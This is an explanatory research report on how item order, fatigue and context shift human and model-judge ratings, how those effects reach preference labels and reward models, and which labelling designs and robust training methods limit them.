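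For careful annotators, the effects are usually small. In the translation data, scores differed by 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on whether the previous item was good or bad. If a rater's scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, that is 0.14 to 0.22 of a point. The probability of a given answer typically changed by 1 to 3 percentage points in yes/no decisions by judges and umpires, and by about 4 to 14 points in crowdworkers' labels when the two answers were equally likely. The effects were several times larger among careless workers and among loan officers with no financial incentive to be accurate. They occurred mainly in close cases, so a clearly good or bad item will usually get the same label wherever it appears.

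## How order effects pass into preference labels and reward models

An order effect changes a preference label only if it shifts the rater's judgment of one reply more than the other, and by enough to reverse the choice. How easily this happens depends on whether the rater sees the replies side by side, scores them one after another, or scores them on separate occasions.

### Two replies side by side

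When the replies appear together, the previous item should shift the annotator's judgments of both by about the same amount, so the shifts cancel. The shifts may still differ a little, because people read one reply and then the other. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and their pairs of replies, so annotators had to uncover the words with a mouse. In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a prompt or reply they had already left. In the rest, they read straight through, so the previous item was fresher in their minds when they read the first reply than when they read the second.

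Side bias doesn't cancel when two replies are compared, because it favours one of them. If side alone caused the slight preference for second replies in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the bias would add ln(41.6% / 36.5%) = 0.13 to the log-odds of choosing the second reply. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1 in log-odds, so that A should win 73.1% of the time. With this bias, A wins 75.6% of the time in second place and 70.5% in first place. The average is 73.0%, so a bias of this size does almost no harm if the sides are random.

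Some annotators may have a stronger side bias. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that individual annotators making aesthetic comparisons chose side A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Part of that could be because side A had better items. But someone who picked one side 70% of the time when the items were equally good would have a b of 0.85. Even with sides assigned at random, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.85 in that person's labels.

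Raters may also alternate between sides. *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (2013) describes two experiments in which people chose freely between two options, and 25 of the 29 participants switched more often than they repeated. When replies are assigned to sides at random, a rater's last choice is unrelated to which reply is now on the left, so alternation acts as noise. The stronger of the two alternation effects that Mathur and colleagues found among reliable crowdworkers would shrink a true gap of 1 only to about 0.98.

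Tired annotators may do the opposite and repeat their last label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 early in the project to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end, so the chance of repeating the last label rose from roughly 30% to 45%. In a preference task, the same habit would mean repeatedly choosing the same side. Randomizing which side each response appears on would turn this into noise too.

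### Thresholds for "tie" and "both are bad"

Many labelling forms let people declare a tie. Their answers then depend on a threshold as well as on the replies. Suppose a rater declares a tie unless one reply seems better by more than t:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B − t)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_B − u_A − t)))

The table shows results for a true gap of 1 as the threshold rises. The last two columns give the gap a developer would estimate by dropping ties or by counting each tie as half a win for each reply.

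| t | A wins | B wins | Tie | Gap, ties dropped | Gap, ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 1.43 | 0.80 |

A still beats B in every case, but the size of its lead now depends on the rater's threshold and how the developer handles ties.

It is unclear whether a tie means that two replies are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), however, reports more ties between closely matched models on the same site, with a median tie rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.4% across all pairs with enough votes.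 The two papers may define ties differently, since ties made up 30% to 40% of the votes that Tang and colleagues analysed.

Voters on Chatbot Arena can also mark both replies as bad, which they should do when neither meets their standard. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that this standard rose. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

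People's choices between the replies were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. However, they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. This drift over months affected people's standard for an acceptable reply much more than their preferences.

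### Replies scored one after another

Developers can also ask for a score for each reply and derive the preference label from the two scores. The shifts then no longer cancel, because each reply follows a different item. Suppose a rater's scores contrast with the previous item:

Rₙ = uₙ − k(uₙ₋₁ − m)

Here k is the strength of the contrast and m is the average quality of all items. If the rater scores A and then B, A's score depends on the item before it, and B's score depends on A. Subtracting one from the other gives:

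R_A − R_B = (u_A − u_B) + k(u_A − u_previous)

Suppose k is 0.2 and the true scores are 2 for the previous item, 5 for A and 5.3 for B. B is better, and the true gap (A minus B) is −0.3. Contrast adds 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6, so the recorded gap is +0.3 and A is wrongly labeled as better. If m is 4, the recorded scores are 5.4 for A and 5.1 for B. With assimilation of the same strength (k = −0.2), the recorded gap would be −0.9, which would give the right label but exaggerate B's lead.

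Order effects reverse the label only when the two items in a pair are fairly close in quality. If the three items' qualities are independent and normally distributed, and there is no random error, a k of 0.2 reverses about 5% of labels. Assimilation of 0.08, roughly the amount implied by the simpler comparison of translation scores, reverses about 2%.

Random order helps here too. If half the raters score A first and the other half score B first, each after a random item, the average recorded gap is (1 + k/2)(u_A − u_B). The influence of the previous item averages out, and the remaining distortion makes the gap 10% larger without changing which item scores higher. But a dataset with only one label per pair still contains the errors in individual labels.

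Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured a simpler effect in this format. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models, and had 94 people score two replies to each from 1 to 100, one after the other. Each person scored 20 pairs, either as text or as speech. The second reply scored 2.6 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.7. When people who read the replies chose a winner, the two scores typically differed by 34 points, so a 2.6-point advantage would rarely change which reply won.

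An item's score can also depend on the other items on the screen. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators scored several translations of the same text together, and including a stronger system's translation lowered another translation's score by about 0.5 points. This effect was smaller than the differences between the systems' average scores.

### Scores pooled across prompts

A developer who trains on scores from many prompts, sessions and people cannot assume that context shifted any two scores by the same amount. The scores may have been given after different items, at different stages of a session or in different years.

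The Arena votes show how badly pooled judgements can mislead. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate from head-to-head votes that a typical model from August 2024 would beat a typical model from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A reward model trained on these votes to predict whether people found a reply acceptable could therefore have missed the improvement.

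### Direct tests of carry-over

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that the order of queries could affect people's answers, but there is still very little direct evidence from preference data. The one clear test is in the Arena study. The platform chooses which models a voter sees, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could check whether voters became harsher just after seeing strong models, and they found that voters did not.

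This is good evidence against a large, immediate contrast effect in "both are bad" votes, but weaker evidence about other effects. A strong model sometimes gives a poor reply, so the model's strength is only a rough measure of the quality of what the voter has just read. Arena voters also write their own prompts and stop when they like, unlike paid annotators working through a queue. And the previous pair could influence which reply a voter chooses without changing the voter's standard for rejecting both. No published study seems to have tested for that influence in labels that developers collected for training.

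Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in scores over 20 pairs, although people who read the replies worked faster as the session went on. The researchers say nobody had previously studied how time on task affects preference annotation. Their main model included the position of each pair in the session but not the quality of the pair before it.

Missing records are probably one reason for the lack of tests. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets both have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's labels. The original HelpSteer2 data, for example, contain average scores without annotator identities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds that datasets often include timestamps but rarely show what a rater had seen before, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

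### What random flips do

If order effects only flip labels at random, a reward model can tolerate quite a lot of them. Suppose each label has a chance f of coming out the wrong way round. If people prefer A with probability p, the data will show A winning with probability:

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

If the true preference for A is 0.80 and 10% of labels are flipped, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. The reward gap that fits the data is the log-odds of A winning, so it falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The table repeats the calculation for other preferences.

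| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The better reply keeps the higher reward, but large reward gaps shrink the most. With 10% of labels flipped, the gap between two replies cannot exceed ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, however strongly people prefer one of them. The flips also shrink every preference's distance from 50% by a fifth, so detecting a weak preference takes about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many labels.

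*Aligning to Illusions* tested this by swapping labels at random in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between replies. The average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for a model with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

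The flips also raised the correlation between a reply's length and its reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. The formula does not predict this increase. At the 50% flip rate, the labels contained no information about quality, but the reward model still favoured longer replies.

Order effects mostly flip close pairs, and another experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that such flips may be especially harmful. Swapping the closest 30% of pairs almost destroyed what the reward model had learned, while swapping the 30% that were furthest apart did much less damage. But the first swap reversed every one of those close pairs, whereas a context shift in a randomly ordered queue would reverse only some, making close pairs less informative rather than consistently wrong.

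*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with noise closer to that kind. The researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, under which close pairs flip most often, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The improvement in reward followed the same trend as before, although the researchers think noisy labels require more comparisons for the trend to show clearly.

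### Errors that a reward model can learn

Errors are more dangerous when they follow something that the reward model can see, such as the topic. Suppose replies about programming are worth 6 on average and replies about history 4, and raters contrast each reply with the previous one with k = 0.2 and m = 5. The arrangement of the queue then changes the average scores:

| Queue | Programming | History | Difference |
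|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Long blocks on one topic | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Topics alternate | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

When raters score each topic in a long block, a programming reply usually follows another good programming reply, which lowers its score. When the topics alternate, a programming reply always follows a weaker history reply, which raises its score. A reward model trained on the scores from either order would learn the wrong difference in quality between the two topics.

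Preference labels between replies to the same prompt largely avoid this problem. Training uses only the difference between the two replies' rewards, so a reward model can't learn from these labels to score one topic higher than another. It can still learn to prefer a certain kind of reply on a topic. If prompts about law came at the end of every session, when tired raters preferred the shortest reply, the model would learn to favor short answers to legal questions.

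Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who spend a long time reading distressing material come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If this affected 20% of labels and raised the chance of choosing such a reply by 15 percentage points in those labels, raters would choose the comforting reply in an otherwise evenly matched pair 53% of the time instead of 50%, and the fitted reward gap would be 0.12.

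Even a gap this small can matter, because the next stage of training amplifies it. That stage usually includes a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, an error of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With Δr = 0.12 and λ = 0.1 (an illustrative value), the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. A model that would otherwise produce the two replies equally often would then produce the favoured one 77% of the time.

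The same calculation applies to side bias if the sides aren't assigned at random. If a developer always showed the newer model's replies second, the bias of 0.13 estimated above would become a reward for whatever distinguishes the newer model's style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no measurements, and it isn't yet known whether raters' emotional state has any such effect, but the calculation applies to any consistent error.

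A systematic labeling error can do little harm to a reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares random label errors with a systematic shift in labels that record degrees of preference. Reward models trained on the shifted labels scored between 0.808 and 0.846 on a standard benchmark, against 0.843 with clean labels. With half the labels replaced at random, the score fell to 0.757. A shift that affects every kind of reply equally probably does little to make the model reward features unrelated to quality.

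### From labelling conditions to trained models

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed that the way people collect labels can affect the models trained on them. They randomly assigned annotators to one of five layouts for questions about hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They then trained a separate set of BERT models, an early type of language model, on the labels from each layout. Beck and colleagues' study of position in a session was part of the same project and used the same layouts.

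The tweets were the same every time, but the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share labelled offensive from 51.6% to 59.0%. On a common test set, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on tweets with and without the label) ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The models also disagreed about individual tweets.

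Some of this disagreement may be chance, because two groups of annotators using the same layout would also produce somewhat different labels. Models also did not do best on test labels from the layout used for their training labels, as they might have if each had learned that layout's quirks. The experiment shows that the labelling form matters, but it did not test the effect of the previous tweet.

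A model can also acquire an order bias that did not come from human raters. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a small evaluator to predict which of two replies people had preferred, using a language model's internal activity as it read them. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but every test had shown the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test, the evaluator was right 94.9% of the time in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. In about three-quarters of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first.

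The evaluator's score is positive when it favours the first reply, so testing both orders makes it possible to separate order from content:

content = (score with A first − score with B first) / 2

order = (score with A first + score with B first) / 2

Suppose an evaluator's score, where positive values favour the first reply, is 2.0 with A first and 0.6 with B first. The evaluator picks the first reply both times, but content contributes 0.7 in favour of A and order contributes 1.3 in favour of whichever reply comes first. Judged by content alone, the evaluator was right 64.7% of the time.

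Human side bias is unlikely to be the cause, because Kirin's training procedure swapped the replies at random. The model's bias rose and fell during training and had disappeared by the fourth of five passes through the data, while accuracy on content stayed nearly constant. Ordinary reward models can't develop this bias because they score each reply separately. The case is a reason for caution about evaluators that read two replies together and about tests that always put the right answer in the same place.

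### Whether there is a stable preference to recover

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that for many labels, people have no existing preference, whereas all these calculations assume that they have one and that the order effect distorts it. Besides answers from people with no opinion, the researchers describe "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 14 of their 44 repeated ratings as constructed preferences.

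Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a very similar request worded differently. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and those annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias and not just noise. A simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look both strict and consistent.

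In *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty people chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the reply they had rejected. This suggests that they did not hold their preferences very firmly, though they may simply have forgotten two unfamiliar texts. It does not show that their original choices were wrong, and ordinary labelling, which involves no swap, would still have recorded those choices.

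An unstable answer can still come from a stable preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. If we ignore ties, we would expect the same rate if each person had a constant 80% chance of preferring one of the replies, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley-Terry model can represent such a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on weak preferences can be reasonable, but object that we can't use a random-choice model to distinguish them from non-attitudes or responses to wording and order.

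They also respond to the objection that more elaborate noise models could solve the problem, arguing that a better model can't recover an opinion the annotator doesn't have. They reject the suggestion that annotators were just careless, because inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. They concede that they don't know how common the problem is in the data developers use, or whether removing inconsistent labels would improve a reward model, which are the questions that matter most in practice.

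### What noise-robust training assumes

Researchers have developed many ways to train on unreliable preference labels. Several modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model. *PORT* (2026) sorts these methods by whether they soften labels that may be wrong, filter out suspicious pairs, or give those pairs less weight.

The simplest correction assumes that every label has the same known chance f of being wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives this version of the loss:

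corrected loss = ((1 − f) × loss with the label as recorded − f × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2f)

With a flip rate of f = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, it equals the loss that clean labels would have given. The correction turns a recorded preference of 0.74 back into (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.80.

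Correcting preference labels with a single flip rate works poorly for order effects, because they flip close pairs much more often than clear ones. Suppose a close pair has a true preference of 0.60 and a flip rate of 30%. The recorded preference will be 0.54, and correcting for a 10% flip rate will raise it only to 0.55. A clear pair might have no flips and a recorded preference of 0.95. The same correction would raise this to 1.06, which is too high to be a probability, and training would keep pushing the two replies' rewards apart.

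Researchers often test their methods with equally simple noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping a random share of pairs as standard practice. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) assumes that labels for a pair are independent, so the variance of their average falls in proportion to their number. If ten annotators saw the pair after the same previous item, their labels might be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging the ten labels would reduce variance only about as much as averaging five independent ones.

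Some methods relax these assumptions, but mostly in ways that don't address order effects. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, which can reduce the influence of a careless one. But a single reliability score can't capture a tendency to judge badly only after an excellent reply. *JABER* (2026) reviews models in which several judges make the same mistake on the same item, which is a different kind of dependence from one label affecting the next.

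*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead guards against the worst flips an attacker could choose within a fixed budget. The method covers flips that depend on earlier labels, provided there aren't too many, but it doesn't use the order of the labels to identify the wrong ones. This kind of caution can also lower performance. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a win rate of 55.0% for ordinary DPO on clean labels, compared with 40.0% and 35.3% for two robust versions.

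Ignoring dependence between successive labels is fairly safe when the items are in random order. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρₑ and neighbouring items have a correlation of ρₓ in some feature, such as topic, and both fade steadily with distance, the variance of the feature's estimated effect on scores is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of about:

(1 + ρₑρₓ) / (1 − ρₑρₓ)

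If the queue is in random order, ρₓ is zero and the factor is 1. If it has long blocks on one topic, ρₓ might be 0.9. With ρₑ at 0.3, the factor is then 1.74, and the developer will be too confident about differences between topics.

None of these methods includes what the annotator judged just before, although adding it would be easy in a dataset that records the order of each person's labels. For pairs shown side by side, a developer could fit:

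P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward_A − reward_B + b × side + a × last choice)))

Side is +1 if A is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Last choice is +1 if the rater's previous pick was on the same side as A is now, and −1 otherwise. Training would estimate a and b together with the rewards, and the developer would leave both terms out when using the reward model. For replies scored one after another, the formula would also need a term for the previous reply's reward.

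## Human evaluation of AI systems and labelling designs that limit order effects

Before collecting ratings, a team can prevent many order effects by changing the task, often with little extra effort. The changes worth making depend on whether the team wants an average over many items, such as a model's overall quality, or an accurate score for each item.

### Why averages can be right when single scores are wrong

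Suppose n people rate the same reply. Across all possible orders, the context shift in one rating has a variance of σ_c², and the random error has a variance of σ_e². If each rater sees the items in a separate random order, the shifts are independent and average out like the random errors:

variance of the average = (σ_c² + σ_e²) / n

If all the raters share one order, and context affects them all in the same way, their ratings of the reply contain the same shift. Adding raters then reduces only the random error:

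variance of the average = σ_c² + σ_e² / n

The table uses a typical context shift of 0.3 points and a typical random error of 0.9 points. The context shift is close to what Pombo and colleagues' results imply for ellipses and fashion photographs.

| Raters | Typical error, separate orders | Typical error, one shared order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
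| 100 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The average of ten raters with separate orders is at least as accurate as the average of any number of raters who share an order. The translation scores roughly fit the shared-order pattern, since averaging fifteen workers' scores instead of using one worker's reduced the gap between translations that followed good ones and translations that followed poor ones by only a third.

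Order effects distort comparisons between models much less. Suppose two models each have 200 replies, mixed at random in one shared order. The order shifts each reply's score by a different amount, so the shifts typically change the difference between the two averages by only 0.3 × √(2/200) = 0.03 points. Mathur and colleagues therefore conclude that rankings of translation systems should be sound, although the scores of single translations remain biased. They also warn that someone could raise a system's average by always placing its output after good translations.

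Error analysis depends on the scores of individual replies and usually starts with the lowest. If many raters share an order and the true quality of replies has a standard deviation of 1, context accounts for 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, of a reply's distance from the average. The score of a reply rated 2 points below average will be about 0.17 points too low, and an analyst may look for a fault in the reply to explain an effect of the neighbouring reply.

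Giving each rater a separate order does not make a single training label more accurate, as the first row of the table shows. When several people label each item, it makes the average of their ratings more accurate and prevents agreement filters from accepting a shift shared across raters as a reliable judgement.

Randomising the order once also helps less in a small contest. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* points out that a random draw is fair beforehand, but that each contest still has only one order. It cites evidence from figure skating, where performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. A comparison of ten models with one demonstration each would have the same problem.

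Averages of yes/no labels can mislead even when the order is random. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, define an item's quality as its log-odds of getting a yes. If one group has items with log-odds of −2.5 and 1.5, and another has two items at −0.5, the mean is −0.5 in both groups, but the first will get 45% yeses and the second 38%. In simulations where groups had equal mean log-odds but very different spreads, a test based on averages wrongly found a difference 18% of the time with 30 ratings per item and 55% of the time with 150. A model that estimated each item's log-odds kept the error rate near the intended 5%. The average is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know what share of replies people will accept.

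### Choosing the order

Showing each rater the items in a separate random order takes almost no effort, because the labelling software only has to reshuffle the list. Mathur and colleagues recommend this because it makes order effects independent noise instead of a systematic bias.

With few raters, random orders may still put a strong item before the same weak one several times. A Williams square avoids this. The table shows one for four items and four raters.

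| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item appears once in every position and comes directly after every other item exactly once. The order isn't balanced for the item two places back. Because an item can't follow itself, the items that come just before the best item are also slightly weaker on average than those that come just before the worst.

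Williams squares seem to improve only slightly on random orders. Li and Ding simulated contests between six items, using settings fitted to real model judges (language models that score or label items). For one judge, Williams squares raised the chance of identifying the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points, and for another they made no detectable difference. The design also needs as many raters as items, or a multiple of that, so a team with 50 replies would have to find 50 raters or split the replies into small blocks. Random orders are probably good enough for most projects.

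### Changing the task

Practice items help people settle on a scale before their scores count. In Toker and colleagues' experiment, three well-chosen reviews at the start cut the average error on the rest by about a fifth. If the error were purely random, a team would need about 1.5 times as many ratings for the same reduction. Three practice items add only 6% to a session of 50, so they are worth adding even if the true benefit is half as large.

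Fixed reference examples can also help raters use a scale consistently over a long project. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* mentions that full-time graders of admissions essays occasionally receive a calibration essay and get feedback if their score is off. Feedback needs some care, because it reversed the order effect in Petrov and Anderson's experiment with dots.

The best evidence for reference items comes from Chatbot Arena, where some models stayed the same for months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined 18 such models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, with an average rise of 1.40 percentage points a month across all 18. When they estimated each month's change from pairs that did not include the model and subtracted it, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month. This method can correct for drift that all raters share,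 but not for the influence of the previous item. Voters also wrote new prompts for the unchanged models, so a fixed set of prompts and replies would be a stricter reference.

Repeated items let a team measure order effects and, with iterated impression inference, correct them. However, each repeat uses a rating that could have gone to a new item. Repeating a tenth of the items is probably enough for a check. If 50 raters each rate ten replies twice, the team gets 500 pairs of ratings. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each reply appears once after a good item and once after a poor one, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.18 points.

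More response categories can weaken contrast, as Wedell, Parducci and Lane found in 1990 when people rated the severity of psychological problems described in case histories. One likely reason is that raters feel less need to spread items evenly over the labels when there are many of them. But fine scales also have problems. The translation scores showed assimilation on a 100-point slider, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that people gave the same reply very different scores on a similar scale.

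Shorter sessions limit fatigue and gradual drift, but they don't rule out carry-over, which can begin with the second item. People also give a larger share of their ratings while still getting used to the task. During that period, errors were larger in Toker and colleagues' data, and assimilation was stronger in the translation scores. A team that shortens sessions should therefore keep the practice items.

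Asking for fewer labels is another way to reduce fatigue. In *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026), 25 people watched recordings of themselves playing games and labelled how they had felt. When they labelled only the moments a model had selected, where their feelings had probably changed, they reported less mental and physical effort and more confidence in their labels, and the quality of the labels did not fall. This method suits a continuous recording, where software can fill in the gaps between labels, better than a set of unrelated replies.

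Comparisons cancel any shift that affects both replies equally, and they were much more stable than absolute verdicts in the Arena data. However, people have to read two replies for each label, and the result doesn't show whether either reply is any good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking both which reply in a pair is better and whether each one is acceptable. A team could then use the first answer for rankings and adjust the second using reference items.

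Raters could also revise earlier scores, or score everything at the end. Wang and Pananjady object that revision lets a biased judge lower the scores of a favourite's rivals, and that both methods require judges to remember a lot. Memory matters less for written replies, which people can reread, but rereading takes time.

### When an algorithm picks the next item

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by asking people about the most informative items, often those a model is least sure about. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on recorded Arena votes to estimate how often voters would find at least one reply acceptable if the site showed a different mix of models. Using the method to choose which votes to reveal gave estimates as precise as those from random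 selection, with 37% to 48% fewer labels.

Voters had already cast all of these votes, so the algorithm's choices could not influence them. In live labelling, its choices could influence the votes, because uncertain items are often close calls, where order effects are largest, and the algorithm may show several similar items in a row.

The analysis is also harder if the algorithm chooses the next text based on the rater's earlier answers. If it follows every "harmful" label with another text that is probably harmful, "harmful" labels will tend to follow each other even when earlier texts have no effect on the rater's judgement. *RSI Arena* (2026), a public comparison of models that ran for four days, had a milder version of this problem. It drew pairs of models uniformly at first, then favoured pairs with close ratings from the third day. More ties on the last two days could therefore reflect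 closer pairs rather than a change in the voters.

A reasonable compromise is to let the algorithm choose a batch of items, shuffle the batch separately for each rater, and update the algorithm only between batches. Chae and colleagues' method already chooses labels in batches. Keeping a random tenth of the items outside the algorithm's control would let the team check for order effects in a sample that the algorithm's choices hadn't affected.

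### Public voting sites

Public voting sites record long sequences of judgements, but the voters partly create those sequences. They write the prompts and decide when to stop, and they may stop because the last replies were poor.

LMArena (2025), which runs Chatbot Arena, released about 140,000 conversations with a session identifier and each vote's position in its session. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. After a vote, the voter can ask a follow-up question, and the site gives two newly drawn models the winning reply as context.

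When LMArena included the later votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell and the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The earlier replies may have changed the models' later replies rather than the voters' judgement, because the models also received them as input. The scores of two Gemini models fell less when the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model.

The same data could answer the simpler question of whether voters tend to choose the side they chose last time. If the site assigns sides at random and voters have no fixed side bias, they should repeat a side about half the time. An analyst should use only votes that follow a clear win. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model continues from the previous reply on its own side, so the two sides no longer start equal. With 10,000 suitable pairs of votes, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a departure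 of about 1.4 percentage points from 50%. Chae and colleagues used the first two votes from 21,685 sessions, so there may well be enough data.

Votes on the same reply after different items are harder to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page describing the released votes, reports that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses a different public arena, which sometimes showed stored answers to later visitors. Of these replays, 93% matched an earlier answer word for word, and whether a visitor got one was unrelated to who the visitor was. Researchers could use such replays to compare votes on an identical answer after good and poor replies. However, the main analysis had only 1,005 decisive votes, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points but not the 1 to 3 points typical of judges and umpires.

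Chen, Zheng and Zhu found no immediate contrast in "both are bad" votes on Arena, and their estimate is fairly precise. When the better model in the previous pair was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of such a vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.07. Any immediate contrast with a model's general strength must therefore be tiny.

The slow rise in raters' standards seems to come largely from outside Arena. For the same pair of models, people's first recorded votes were 1.25 percentage points harsher for each month later they arrived. Earlier votes on Arena can't explain this, but experience with better AI systems elsewhere might.

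### Model judges

When a model judge scores each reply in a fresh conversation, earlier replies can't affect its score, but the prompt can still include earlier judgements. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies systems that revise a text several times and leave an earlier score in the prompt, and concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. The test prompts also included the attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

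Fresh conversations don't make different judges equally strict either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of more than 100,000 essay scores, found that the judges all had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56. The largest effect was that some judges gave higher scores overall than others, which a correlation doesn't measure.

Carry-over becomes possible again when people put several items into one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 items per task, both one at a time and in random batches of 25. The table shows how many decisions changed when the researchers regrouped the items.

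| Task | Changed in a new random batch | Changed after renaming items or rewording instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in online comments | 13% to 16% | 4% to 7% |
| Grading short answers | 11% to 22% | 4% to 8% |
| Star ratings, four or more | 3% to 4% | 1% to 2% |

The problem barely showed up in accuracy. On the first two tasks, AUROC (the chance that a judge scores a random positive example above a random negative one) changed by between −0.033 and +0.010. Many decisions can change without much loss of accuracy if about as many become right as become wrong. Even a context that contributes 1% of the variance in scores makes about 4.5% of decisions differ between two batches, if half the items are above the threshold and scores are normally distributed.

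To find the source of the effect, Xie and Alanwar then replaced the judges' earlier verdicts, which changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the next item they tested. Replacing the other texts changed 9% to 26%. In people, too, both the previous item and their response to it can influence the next rating.

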